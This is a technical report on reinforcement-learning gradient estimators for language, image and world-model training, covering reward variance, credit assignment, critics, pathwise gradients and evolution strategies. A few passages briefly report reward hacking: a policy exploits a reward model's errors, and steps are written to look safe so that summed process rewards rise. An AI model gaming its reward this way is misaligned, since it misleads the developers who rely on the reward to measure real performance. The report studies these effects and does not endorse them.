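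They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which were small and dated even then. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose outputs received low rewards with almost no variation. One was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often just continued the passage, so all its likely outputs received roughly the same low reward. PPO raised the reward on such prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its reward was 0.48 under PPO but only 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning.

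Poor exploration could explain that result as well as a vanishing gradient could, because PPO may never have sampled a good answer. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then set the reward at 1 for a single label and −1 for all others. For some examples, the rewarded label was one that the first stage of training had made unlikely. Training on the exact reward gradient failed to reach high rewards on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. This rules out sampling error as the whole explanation. In a simplified linear model, they also proved that the time needed grows with 1/(standard deviation)² for training on rewards but only with ln(1/standard deviation)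 for supervised training. Ignoring constant factors, a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 10,000 for rewards and 4.6 for supervised training.

A short supervised phase helped, but larger step sizes, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied outputs did not. On NarrativeQA, supervised training on 1% of the inputs, for 40% of the usual number of steps, was enough for PPO to reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. The standard order of training stages has the same benefit because earlier stages make at least some good answers likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero skipped the supervised stage, which is consistent with the theorem if the pretrained model already solves some of the problems some of the time.

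In a follow-up paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the result to reward models. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the right order. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the likely answers almost the same reward. The paper proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to (average reward variance)^(−1/3), however accurate the reward model is. The variance here is the spread of rewards across the answers of the model being trained, not the sampling noise that baselines reduce.

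To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models on the same overall scale. A high-quality reward model stood in for true human preferences. Another model ranked answers exactly as this one did but gave them rewards that were closer together, with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first few epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly.

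Accuracy still mattered in longer runs. With imperfect reward models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could then fall as the language model exploited the reward models' errors. Of the measures tested, an average of variance and accuracy correlated best with the first-epoch gain in true reward, at 0.94 compared with 0.83 for variance alone.

GRPO partly compensates for a small spread in rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. In a group of eight with one correct answer, this raises that answer's advantage from 0.88 to 2.65. The division doesn't help when no answer in the group is correct.

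### Credit assignment over long rollouts

The four-token example has only one choice, but in practice one reward covers thousands. Working out which of these choices caused the success or failure is the problem of credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this problem, gives an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Agents that use tools can produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in a rollout. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

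GRPO does not try to assign credit to individual moves within a rollout. If an agent makes 63 sensible moves and one fatal mistake, all 64 get the same negative advantage. Williams's version for long episodes did the same, and he found it especially slow because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

The update is still right on average. A token with no influence on the outcome appears in successes and failures at the same rate, so its positive and negative updates cancel over many rollouts but add noise until then. Suppose one token in a 10,000-token answer decides the outcome and every token's gradient is about the same size. The useful part of the update is no larger than in a one-token answer, but 10,000 unrelated terms make the noise about √10,000 = 100 times larger. "Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs" (Schulman et al.) notes more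 generally that the variance of the score-function gradient often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables.

Zhang argues that one advantage per rollout works reasonably well for mathematical reasoning but breaks down for agents that take dozens of turns. He cites experiments in which PPO with a single reward per rollout failed to learn multi-turn tasks. More recent evidence suggests that extra rollouts can make up for coarse credit assignment, so the problem is largely the compute they require. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared GRPO with PPO and found that GRPO needs larger batches to match PPO as tasks get longer.

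#### Value functions

A critic can give different tokens different credit. Suppose a solution has a 50% chance of success until the model makes an algebra mistake, which lowers the chance to 10%, and the final answer is wrong. GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage. If the critic's prediction is the baseline instead, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the chance of success predicted just before that token. This is −0.5 for every token up to and including the mistake, and −0.1 for every token after it.

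The critic's predictions can also replace the final reward, a practice called bootstrapping. Each step's advantage is then the change in the prediction from before the step to after it. The mistake gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, the correct steps before it get 0, and the later steps share the remaining −0.1. Bootstrapping isolates the mistake and removes much of the noise, but an inaccurate critic can now shift the average update. When the critic is used only as a baseline, its errors add noise but leave the average unchanged. PPO implementations usually blend the two methods through an adjustable parameter.

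Training an accurate critic is difficult. *DeepSeekMath* gave two reasons for dropping it. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs much more memory and computation, and only the last token receives a reward, which makes it hard to learn accurate predictions for the others. VinePPO works without a critic. It estimates the chance of success from the middle of an answer by generating several continuations and averaging their rewards. Zhang reports that it outperformed ordinary PPO on GSM8K and MATH in its developers' tests. But it multiplies the amount of text to generate, and generation is already the most resource-intensive part of training.

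#### Process rewards

Another approach is to use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Training uses these scores alongside or instead of the final result. Either people or a program can label the steps used to train the model. In Math-Shepherd, a program generates several continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer.

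*DeepSeekMath* tried both kinds of reward with GRPO on a model with 1.3 billion weights, and step-by-step scores gave better results than final scores alone. Final scores were later preferred anyway, partly because of the quality of the step labels. The same paper notes that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a dataset carefully labeled by trained annotators, were wrong. A model under training can also exploit the scores. Zhang describes PURE, whose developers argue that adding up step rewards encourages a model to write safe-looking steps that raise the total without making the answer more correct. PURE instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps, so good steps cannot offset a bad one. A verifier that checks the final answer avoids both problems, although it can have faults of its own.

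#### The return of the critic

Critics have attracted new interest as rollouts have become longer and required more computing. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found that PPO generally did better with small batches. With large ones, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping and matched those that used it lightly. Theory predicts this, because more rollouts average out GRPO's noise but cannot remove a critic's systematic errors. In the paper's runs with agents that work in a computer terminal, generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time. At small computing budgets, PPO's critic was worthwhile even after counting the computing needed to train it. At large budgets, GRPO matched PPO with less computing. Each of the two language-model settings used only one starting model, so the crossover points may differ for other models.

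*Unlocking the Critic* disputes one of the reasons for abandoning critics. It attributes the instability of long training runs to how PPO updates the policy, and reports that the instability lessens when each update is small and has low variance. In its main experiment, a frozen critic from an earlier PPO run supplied the only reward for further training on mathematics. The resulting policy matched ordinary PPO on solutions of up to 5,120 tokens, without using correct answers in the training loop.

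*Le Critique* (2026) tries to make the critic more accurate by giving it information that the policy doesn't have, such as a reference solution or the results of other attempts at the same problem. The baseline proof still holds because a baseline can use any information that doesn't depend on the token whose advantage it helps to compute.

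## Differentiating through the model's outputs and through the environment

Critics and baselines make the score-function gradient less noisy, but the update still uses only the reward's value. A pathwise gradient also uses the reward's slope, by differentiating the reward through the sampled output. This requires a reward with a useful derivative and outputs that can vary continuously.

### Writing a sample as a function of noise

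Suppose a model has a single weight, m, and its output is x = m + noise, where the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training should lower the average of x². As in the earlier example of a pathwise gradient, the noise doesn't depend on the weight, so the derivative can move inside the average:

derivative of the average of (m + noise)² = average of 2(m + noise)

Each sample therefore gives the estimate 2x. In a larger model, the output is a more complicated function of the weights and the noise. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is the derivative of the evaluation with respect to the output, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight.

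The score-function gradient treats x as a draw from a normal distribution with mean m. The derivative of ln p(x) with respect to m is then x − m, which is the noise, so the estimate is x² × noise. Let m = 1. If the noise is 0.5, the pathwise estimate is 3 and the score-function estimate is 1.125. If the noise is −0.5, the estimates are 1 and −0.125.

Both estimates average 2, the exact derivative of m² + 1 at m = 1. The pathwise estimate has a variance of 4. The score-function estimate expands to noise + 2 noise² + noise³, whose mean square is 34, so its variance is 34 − 2² = 30. Reaching a standard error of 10% takes 100 samples with the pathwise estimate and 750 with the score-function estimate. Subtracting the average evaluation as a baseline lowers the score-function estimate's variance from 30 to 18.

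The difference grows with more outputs. If 100 such weights each produce their own x and the evaluation is the sum of the 100 squares, the pathwise estimate for each weight still has a variance of 4, because the derivative separates that weight's contribution from the rest. The score-function estimate multiplies the whole sum by one weight's noise, so the other 99 squares add only error. Its variance is 612 even with the baseline.

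The comparison can also go the other way. Here are the two estimates for three evaluations of the same x, with m = 1 and no baseline:

| Evaluation | True gradient | Pathwise average | Pathwise variance | Score-function average | Score-function variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| cos(10x) | about 0 | about 0 | 50 | about 0 | 0.5 |

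The second row is a pass-or-fail test. Raising m makes a pass more likely, so the true gradient is positive. But the result of any individual test is flat on both sides of zero, so every pathwise estimate is exactly 0. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses this step function as its basic example of a biased pathwise gradient. It points out that the samples are identical, so an engineer who checked only their spread would think the estimate was excellent. In the third row, the pathwise estimate is right on average but noisy, because the slope of a rapidly oscillating function is steep almost everywhere and indicates nothing about the overall trend.

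### Why a reward becomes a black box

Mohamed and colleagues distinguish costs that aren't differentiable from black-box costs, where only the output can be observed. Language models add another obstacle to differentiation because their outputs are discrete. These obstacles often occur together but have different remedies.

A person's verdict on an essay, a website's response to an agent, and the motion of a real robot have no known formula to differentiate. The usual remedy is to train a differentiable network to imitate the unknown process.

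A verifier for mathematics problems gives no useful gradient, even when its code is fully known. It compares the model's answer with the correct one and returns 0 or 1. Small changes almost never alter that result, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Sampled tokens block backpropagation even when the evaluation is smooth. A reward model receives each token as an embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table, and backpropagation can compute how the score changes with those numbers. But a tiny change in the policy's weights either leaves the sampled token unchanged or replaces it with another, such as "blue" instead of "grey", with nothing in between. The chain of derivatives therefore breaks between the reward model and the policy.

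The reward model in RLHF has a known formula and a nonzero derivative, so the only obstacle to backpropagating from the reward to the language model is that the tokens between them are discrete. PPO uses only the reward model's score. Other methods backpropagate through the same kind of reward model, using approximations at the tokens. Whether feedback is black-box therefore depends partly on the training method, and classifying methods by the derivative requires checking what each method uses as well as where the reward comes from.

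### Learning a differentiable copy of the environment

In a 1990 report, *Making the World Differentiable*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to get gradients when the environment is unknown. One recurrent network chooses actions and another learns to predict what the environment will return, including rewards. Training then passes the derivative of the predicted reward back through the second network into the first.

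Jordan and Rumelhart (1992), in *Forward Models*, described a closely related setting as supervised learning with a "distal teacher". The teacher specifies the desired result, such as where a robot's hand should end up, but not the joint movements needed to get it there. The learner first trains a model of how actions lead to results, then backpropagates the error in the result through that model to get an error for the action.

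The learned model needn't be exact. In the two-weight network from the start of this report, suppose the first weight determines the action and the environment replaces the second weight. An input of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give an action of 1. Suppose the environment multiplies actions by 2.5, while the learned model multiplies them by 3. The observed result is 2.5, the target is 2, and the derivative of the squared error with respect to the result is 1. Passing it through the model gives a derivative of 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 for the weight, where the exact answer is 5. The step is too long but in the right direction, and the updates stop only when the observed result reaches the target. If the learned model multiplied actions by a negative number instead, the updates would move the weight in the wrong direction.

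The Dreamer agents, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, apply the idea to robots and video games. Each has a world model, a network that compresses the agent's observations into a state and predicts the next state and reward for a given action. The policy is trained on trajectories generated by the world model. *Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first version, which used pathwise gradients throughout, differentiating predicted rewards and values through the predicted states and the actions.

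DreamerV2 replaced the continuous states with discrete ones to model Atari games better. Sampling a discrete state blocks the derivative, so the agent used a straight-through estimate. The forward pass uses the sampled state, while the backward pass treats the sample as if it were the vector of probabilities. The resulting gradient has low variance but is biased.

The bias in the straight-through estimate can be large enough to reverse its sign. Suppose a model chooses 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the reward is (choice − 0.4)². Choosing 1 earns 0.36 and choosing 0 earns 0.16, so the average reward rises with the probability of 1 at a rate of 0.20. Instead of this difference, the straight-through estimate uses the slope of the reward at the model's choice, which is 1.2 at 1 and −0.8 at 0. Its average is 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.20, so training would make the better choice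 less likely.

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) compared the two estimators for training DreamerV2's policy. REINFORCE worked substantially better on Atari, where the actions are discrete, while backpropagation through the world model worked substantially better on continuous control tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid walk. They reasoned that the policy could learn faster at first with the biased gradient but could reach a better solution with the unbiased one.

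*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which uses REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions. It still uses straight-through gradients, but only to train the world model. DreamerV3 was designed to work across more than 150 tasks with one configuration, so an estimator that handles both kinds of action was probably attractive, even if backpropagation was better on some tasks.

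Dreamer 4 uses even less of the evaluation, because its policy learns only from the sign of each advantage. The method, called PMPO, makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. It averages the two groups separately, so that each has equal weight, and adds a penalty for moving away from the policy learned from human play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) explains that using only the sign gives equal attention to tasks whose rewards differ in scale, without normalizing the returns. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its policy learns by a score-function method, even though its world model is a neural network that backpropagation can pass through from end to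 end.

Other developers still differentiate through their models. *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) trains a policy by passing gradients through the world model's transitions. *DiffDreamer* (2026) combines a learned world model with a differentiable simulator to fly quadrotor drones. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses the derivatives for planning. It takes a few candidate action sequences from a policy and improves each by gradient ascent on the predicted return, instead of testing thousands of random sequences as a standard planner would.

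All of these methods depend on the accuracy of the model. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), if the learned dynamics are wrong in states the policy visits, the gradients can lead the policy towards behavior that works only inside the model. REINFORCE on imagined trajectories has the same weakness, since its rewards come from the same model. A pathwise gradient also depends on the model's derivatives, which can be wrong even when the model predicts values accurately.

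### Chaos and discontinuities

An exact model doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. One example is a model that repeatedly applies a rule, which doubles a number if it is below one half and otherwise doubles 1 minus the number. If the starting number is between 0 and 1, every result is too. But each step multiplies the derivative by 2 or −2, so after 30 steps the derivative of the result with respect to the starting number is about plus or minus a billion.

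If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the starting value, the huge positive and negative derivatives almost cancel on average, because the average result barely depends on the starting value. The pathwise estimate is correct on average but has a variance of about 10¹⁸. The variance of the score-function estimate can't exceed 100, since the result is at most 1 and the score is the noise divided by 0.1².

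This is chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz et al., 2021) found the same failure in recurrent networks, physics simulations and the training of learned optimizers. The paper traced it to how strongly the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, stretches small differences. If each step stretches a difference by a factor of 1.2, then 100 steps stretch it by a factor of about 80 million.

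Engineers often deal with exploding gradients by clipping, which shortens any gradient above a maximum length. *PIPPS* (2019) argues that this doesn't solve the problem in chaotic systems, because the gradient's direction becomes random as well as its length, and clipping only limits the length.

A better remedy is to limit how much the system stretches differences. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) found that when policies were trained through learned models, the variance of pathwise gradients grew exponentially with the number of predicted steps. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of a network can stretch its input, greatly reduced the variance at every length tested. Another method, SHAC, cuts the rollout short and uses a critic's prediction for the rest.

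Contact between objects causes a different problem. A ball thrown slightly too low hits a wall, while one thrown slightly higher clears it and travels much further. The distance jumps at the height where the ball just clears the wall, and no single trajectory's derivative reflects that jump. Simulators often replace such jumps with steep but continuous ramps, which in theory makes the pathwise gradient unbiased again. Suh and colleagues showed that it can still look biased in practice. They describe an estimate that equals 0 with probability 1 − β and 1/β with probability β, so its average is 1 for any β. But if β is 0.001, a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros, and then both the estimated gradient and its apparent variance are 0.

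This undermines a common way of combining the two estimators, which gives each a weight according to the other's variance:

weight on the pathwise estimate = score-function variance / (score-function variance + pathwise variance)

For x², the weight on the pathwise estimate is 30/34, or 0.88. If the two estimates use separate samples, their combination has a variance of 3.5, lower than either alone. For the pass-or-fail test, the pathwise variance is 0, so the rule puts all the weight on an estimate that is always wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore reduced the weight whenever the pathwise estimate differed too much from the score-function estimate, allowing for the uncertainty in the score-function estimate.

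Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, object that the score-function estimate is usually too noisy to serve as a check, and that the earlier method needs separate tuning for each task. Their own test uses the fact that if a smooth function varies a lot between samples, its slope must vary too. With the setting from their experiments, and ignoring sampling error, the test requires a slope variance of at least 0.4 for x², and the actual variance is 4. For the pass-or-fail evaluation, the test requires at least 0.19 but the variance is 0, so their method switches to the score-function gradient. Their method matched or beat the earlier one on the earlier one's benchmarks without separate tuning.

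On standard robotics tasks, they found that detecting discontinuities was mostly unnecessary. Weighting the two estimators by variance at each time step gave strong results without it. Noise therefore seems to be the main obstacle in those tasks, and the hidden bias that Suh and colleagues identified matters less there than in examples built to produce it.

### Gumbel-softmax and GRADE

To apply a pathwise gradient to a language model, engineers have to write the choice of a token as a function of the logits and outside noise. One standard method adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. But the choice still changes discontinuously as the logits change, so the Gumbel-softmax method instead divides the totals by a temperature and applies a softmax to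 them.

In the four-token example, the logits of "blue", "grey", "red" and "loud" are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. If the noise is 2.0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.5, the totals are 2.00, 0.79, 1.40 and 0.89, and ordinary sampling would pick "blue". The relaxed sample is a mixture that depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | blue | grey | red | loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
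| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model's next step receives the average of the four embeddings, weighted by this mixture. The average changes smoothly with the logits, so the derivative of a reward model's score can pass through it. At high temperatures, though, the reward model scores a blend of words that no text contains, and the gradient is that of the blend's score. At low temperatures the blend is close to a real token, but the derivative is near zero for most samples and very large for a few.

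Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, tested this approach on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone, using up to 64 tokens. A second network with the same architecture and vocabulary, trained on 5,000 labeled reviews, supplied the reward. Each method trained for 250 steps with 16 outputs per step. The best version combined Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimate, so that the reward model read real tokens in the forward pass. On 25,000 held-out prompts, the average rewards were:

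| Method | Test reward |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 |
| Plain Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 |
| PPO | 0.510 |

Nel attributes the result to less noisy gradients. The reported noise was 0.003 for the straight-through version and 0.050 for REINFORCE, but 68.44 for plain Gumbel-softmax, more than a thousand times REINFORCE's. This contradicts the paper's proposition that, under mild conditions, a Gumbel-softmax gradient is never noisier than a REINFORCE gradient. In a 64-token answer, the derivative passes through 64 successive steps, and some gradients exploded, as in the chaotic systems above.

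The bias was also larger than planned. The temperature was supposed to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 during training, but after 250 steps it had reached only about 1.82. At that temperature, the backward pass treats each token as a broad mixture, like the one in the first row of the temperature table.

The comparison with REINFORCE is also less decisive than it looks from the scores. All methods used the same learning rate, and after 250 steps REINFORCE had barely moved the model from its starting point, while the straight-through version had moved it a long way. A larger learning rate for REINFORCE might have narrowed the gap. The study also describes only one reward model, so the test measures performance on new prompts but not whether another evaluator would give similar scores. This limitation is especially important because a method that uses the reward model's derivatives can find that model's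 errors more directly than one that uses only its scores.

GRADE works only with a differentiable reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary. The straight-through version produces real text that any verifier could grade, but a verifier would provide no derivative to backpropagate.

### Reward gradients in image models

Image diffusion models avoid the problem of discrete tokens. They start from random noise and remove it over several dozen steps. Each intermediate image is a grid of continuous values, so the final image is a differentiable function of the weights and the noise. When the reward comes from a neural network, such as a classifier trained to predict how attractive people find an image, the reward is also differentiable with respect to the weights.

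Researchers have therefore compared the two approaches directly on image models. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action and uses the score-function gradient. This method works with any reward, including the image's compressed file size. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) instead backpropagates the reward through the sampling process. The paper reports that this was more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning when the reward came from an aesthetic classifier.

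Backpropagating through every step needs a lot of memory, so they also tried stopping the backward pass after the last few steps, or even the last one, and the shorter versions still worked well. Because the optimization was so efficient, the images could lose their variety as the model converged on whatever the classifier scored most highly. The speed-up is evidence that slopes are very useful when the outputs are continuous and the reward is smooth, but it doesn't carry over to a verifier that marks text right or wrong.

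### Using a judge's gradients to assign credit

*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model judge's gradients to divide a reward among the tokens of a response, without backpropagating the gradients into the policy's weights. The judge takes a response and outputs "True" or "False" for a question such as whether the response meets a given medical criterion. Ordinary training would use only this verdict. *Grad2Reward* also backpropagates from the verdict to the embedding of each token in the response. Multiplying each gradient by its embedding estimates how much that token contributed to the verdict, and a softmax turns the estimates into shares that add up to 1. Each token receives its share of the reward, and a token-level version of GRPO then trains the policy.

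This is still a score-function gradient. The derivatives determine how the reward is divided, and the policy learns from the resulting numbers. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so no stronger model supplied the feedback.

On HealthBench, a set of medical questions graded against detailed criteria, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 32.2 before training, 39.5 after ordinary GRPO and 44.5 after Grad2Reward. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1. On HealthBench and another medical dataset, Grad2Reward matched GRPO's performance in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps. A different, larger model did the main grading, which reduces the risk that the policy had only learned to score well with its own judge.

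Results depend heavily on how the gradients are used. Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing the reward by the length of each token's gradient, ignoring its direction, and reported that this beat GRPO on all four datasets. But the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the GRPO scores in their main results, the length-based versions did better on two datasets and worse on two, while the full method did better on all four.

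Dividing the reward also means that the average update no longer exactly follows the gradient of the judge's verdict. In their version of GRPO, each token gets credit for its own share of the reward and the shares of later tokens, but not for those of earlier ones. But the judge assigns the shares after reading the whole response, so a token can also affect the shares of earlier tokens. For example, if the last sentence turns a failing answer into a passing one, it creates the entire reward but receives only its own share. The results suggest that finer credit can be worth this bias.

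### The value-gradient hypothesis

GRPO has no critic and usually gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, yet it trains models to write long solutions. In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) propose that this works because the backward pass already carries an approximate pathwise signal.

Their argument begins with a rollout in which every step is differentiable. At each step, backpropagation computes the derivative of the future reward with respect to the current state. The average of this derivative over the noise equals the slope of the value function, which predicts future reward from the state. If actions are continuous and consist of a mean plus noise, the score-function and pathwise gradients have the same average, as in the x² example, where both averaged 2.

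Real rollouts consist of tokens. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, one position influences the next by two routes. The attention mechanism lets later positions read the internal states of earlier ones, and backpropagation can follow this route. The other route goes through the sampled token, where the derivative breaks. They argue that the missing part is small when the model is nearly certain of its next token, with an upper limit of

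C × √(entropy / ln of vocabulary size)

where entropy measures the model's uncertainty and C is a constant that depends on the embeddings. The square root makes this limit fall slowly. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four of them, the factor after C is 0.33. Reducing the entropy to less than a hundredth of that level lowers the factor only to about 0.03.

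Training signals reach earlier positions through attention, but they reflect how earlier computation affects the probability of later words and contain no information about the slope of the reward. If the model's reading of a question affects a word 500 tokens later, the gradient of that word's log-probability passes back to the earlier computation. With one advantage per rollout and no clipping, the whole update is that advantage multiplied by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. The evaluation contributes only a single number, so two verifiers that gave the rollout the same advantage for opposite reasons would produce identical updates. Supervised fine-tuning on the same text would send the same signals through attention, apart from the multiplier.

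A verifier has no such slope because its only input is the text. If the tokens stay fixed, changes in the model's internal states cannot change the reward. The weights affect the reward only by changing which tokens the model samples, and the score-function gradient already accounts for that effect.

Another problem is that the formulas follow the signal between the last-layer states of different positions. By the paper's definition of a transformer, each layer takes the states of the layer below as input, so no later position uses an earlier position's last-layer state, and the derivative between the two states is zero. The argument would have to use lower layers instead.

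Regardless of these details, the hypothesis also predicts that the gain from reinforcement learning is proportional to the strength of the usable signal multiplied by the "headroom", a measure of how much reward the model could gain by favoring the better outputs it already produces. Asadulaev and colleagues tested this on 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B saved between 50,000 and 1 million pretraining steps. The model had to copy one of four labels from its prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct label. After 10 to 30 GRPO updates on each checkpoint, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual gains was about 0.60.

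That correlation is only weak support for the idea about attention. When its adjustable constant is small, the headroom term is proportional to the variance of the reward, and Razin and colleagues had already shown that gradients vanish when rewards barely vary. A second correlation of 0.73, between a combined score and the reward after training, arises partly because both include the reward before training. The task also used a reward that is differentiable in the logits, unlike a verifier's. It had a single answer token, so it couldn't test whether attention carries credit across a long rollout.

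## Evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights

PPO and GRPO never differentiate the reward, but they still use backpropagation to find which changes to the weights would make a sampled answer more likely. Evolution strategies, or ES, need no backpropagation. The engineer makes random changes to the weights, scores each changed copy of the model, and moves the original toward the changes that scored well. Researchers borrow terms from biology, calling the copies a "population" and each copy's score its "fitness."

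### One training step

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with a simple version of the algorithm. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution for every weight, multiply it by a noise scale of 0.001, and add it to that weight. Repeat this 30 times to get 30 changed copies.
2. Have each copy answer the same training questions, and average its rewards into one score.
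3. Subtract the population's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does within a group of answers.
4. Multiply each copy's random numbers by its normalized score, average the results over the population, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.

The copies always output their most probable next token, so all the differences between their scores come from the weights. Each copy takes up almost no storage, because the software keeps only the seed of the random number generator and uses it to recreate the billions of random numbers when needed. Training only runs the model forwards, so it needs much less memory than backpropagation, which has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass.

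### A score-function gradient over the weights

In PPO and GRPO, the random choice is the output. In ES, it is the weights themselves. Let m be the current value of a weight and w = m + change, where the change comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The aim is to raise the average fitness f(w) over these random changes. The log-derivative identity gives:

gradient with respect to m = average of f(w) × (derivative of ln p(w) with respect to m)

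In the earlier x² example, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1, this derivative was the noise itself. With a standard deviation of σ, it is the change divided by σ², so

gradient = average of fitness × change / σ²

In a network with billions of weights, the same formula applies to each one, using that weight's own change and the copy's single score. The method differentiates only the bell curve that produced the changes, so the formula stays the same even if the network contains rounding, table lookups or calls to another program.

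Suppose the fitness is −w², the weight is 1 and σ is 0.1. A change of +0.1 gives a fitness of −1.21, and a change of −0.1 gives −0.81. The two estimates are

−1.21 × 0.1 / 0.01 = −12.1 and −0.81 × (−0.1) / 0.01 = 8.1

Their average is −2, which is the true derivative of −w² at w = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the update moves the weight from 1 to 0.8 and raises the fitness from −1 to −0.64.

Each estimate is far from −2 on its own, but a baseline helps here too. If we first subtract the unchanged model's fitness of −1, the estimates become −2.1 and −1.9.

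### Noise and the number of weights

The estimate becomes noisier if the model has a second weight that has no effect on the fitness. If the first copy raises both weights by 0.1 and the second lowers both by 0.1, the scores are still −1.21 and −0.81, so the estimated slope for the second weight is also −2. Another pair of copies, which changes the two weights in opposite directions, gives it a slope of +2. These errors cancel on average, but each step still changes every irrelevant weight at random. With d such weights, the combined length of these changes grows with √d.

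*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) compares the useful part of an update, which follows the true gradient, with the sideways part, which is at right angles to it. If the fitness is close to linear, a step of size α moves the model an average of α along the gradient and about α × √((d − 1)/N) sideways, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies in the population. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times the useful movement. Making the two equal would take about 7 billion copies.

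Training still works because most sideways movement barely affects the reward. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) model this movement as a random walk. Its squared distance after T steps is α²Td/N, where α is the step size, d is the number of weights and N is the population size. For a run with about 4 billion weights, 100 steps of size 0.00075 and a population of 30, the formula predicts a total distance of about 87, and they measured 87.3. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 on the same task and reached nearly the same accuracy.

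A larger population therefore helps only until the sideways movement stops doing damage. Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per step leveled off at a population of about 30 for a model with 7 billion weights learning to solve small Sudoku puzzles. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that larger models can be trained with fewer copies. Reducing the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training reward by 0.035 for a model with 0.5 billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion.

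ES also avoids the extra noise that long answers add when a method samples each token. It randomly changes each copy's weights once, before the copy generates an answer, so a longer answer adds no new random choices. ES still has to estimate which weight changes improved the reward, but it doesn't have to estimate the effect of each token.

#### Improving when every copy is worse

Dailey and colleagues noticed that training often keeps improving the model even after every changed copy starts to score below it. This can happen in the −w² example if the weight is 0.1, with a fitness of −0.01, and the changes are +1 and −1. The copies again score −1.21 and −0.81, both far worse than the original, but the estimated slope is (−1.21 + 0.81)/2 = −0.2, which is exactly right. The curvature lowers both scores by 1 point, so the difference between them comes only from the slope.

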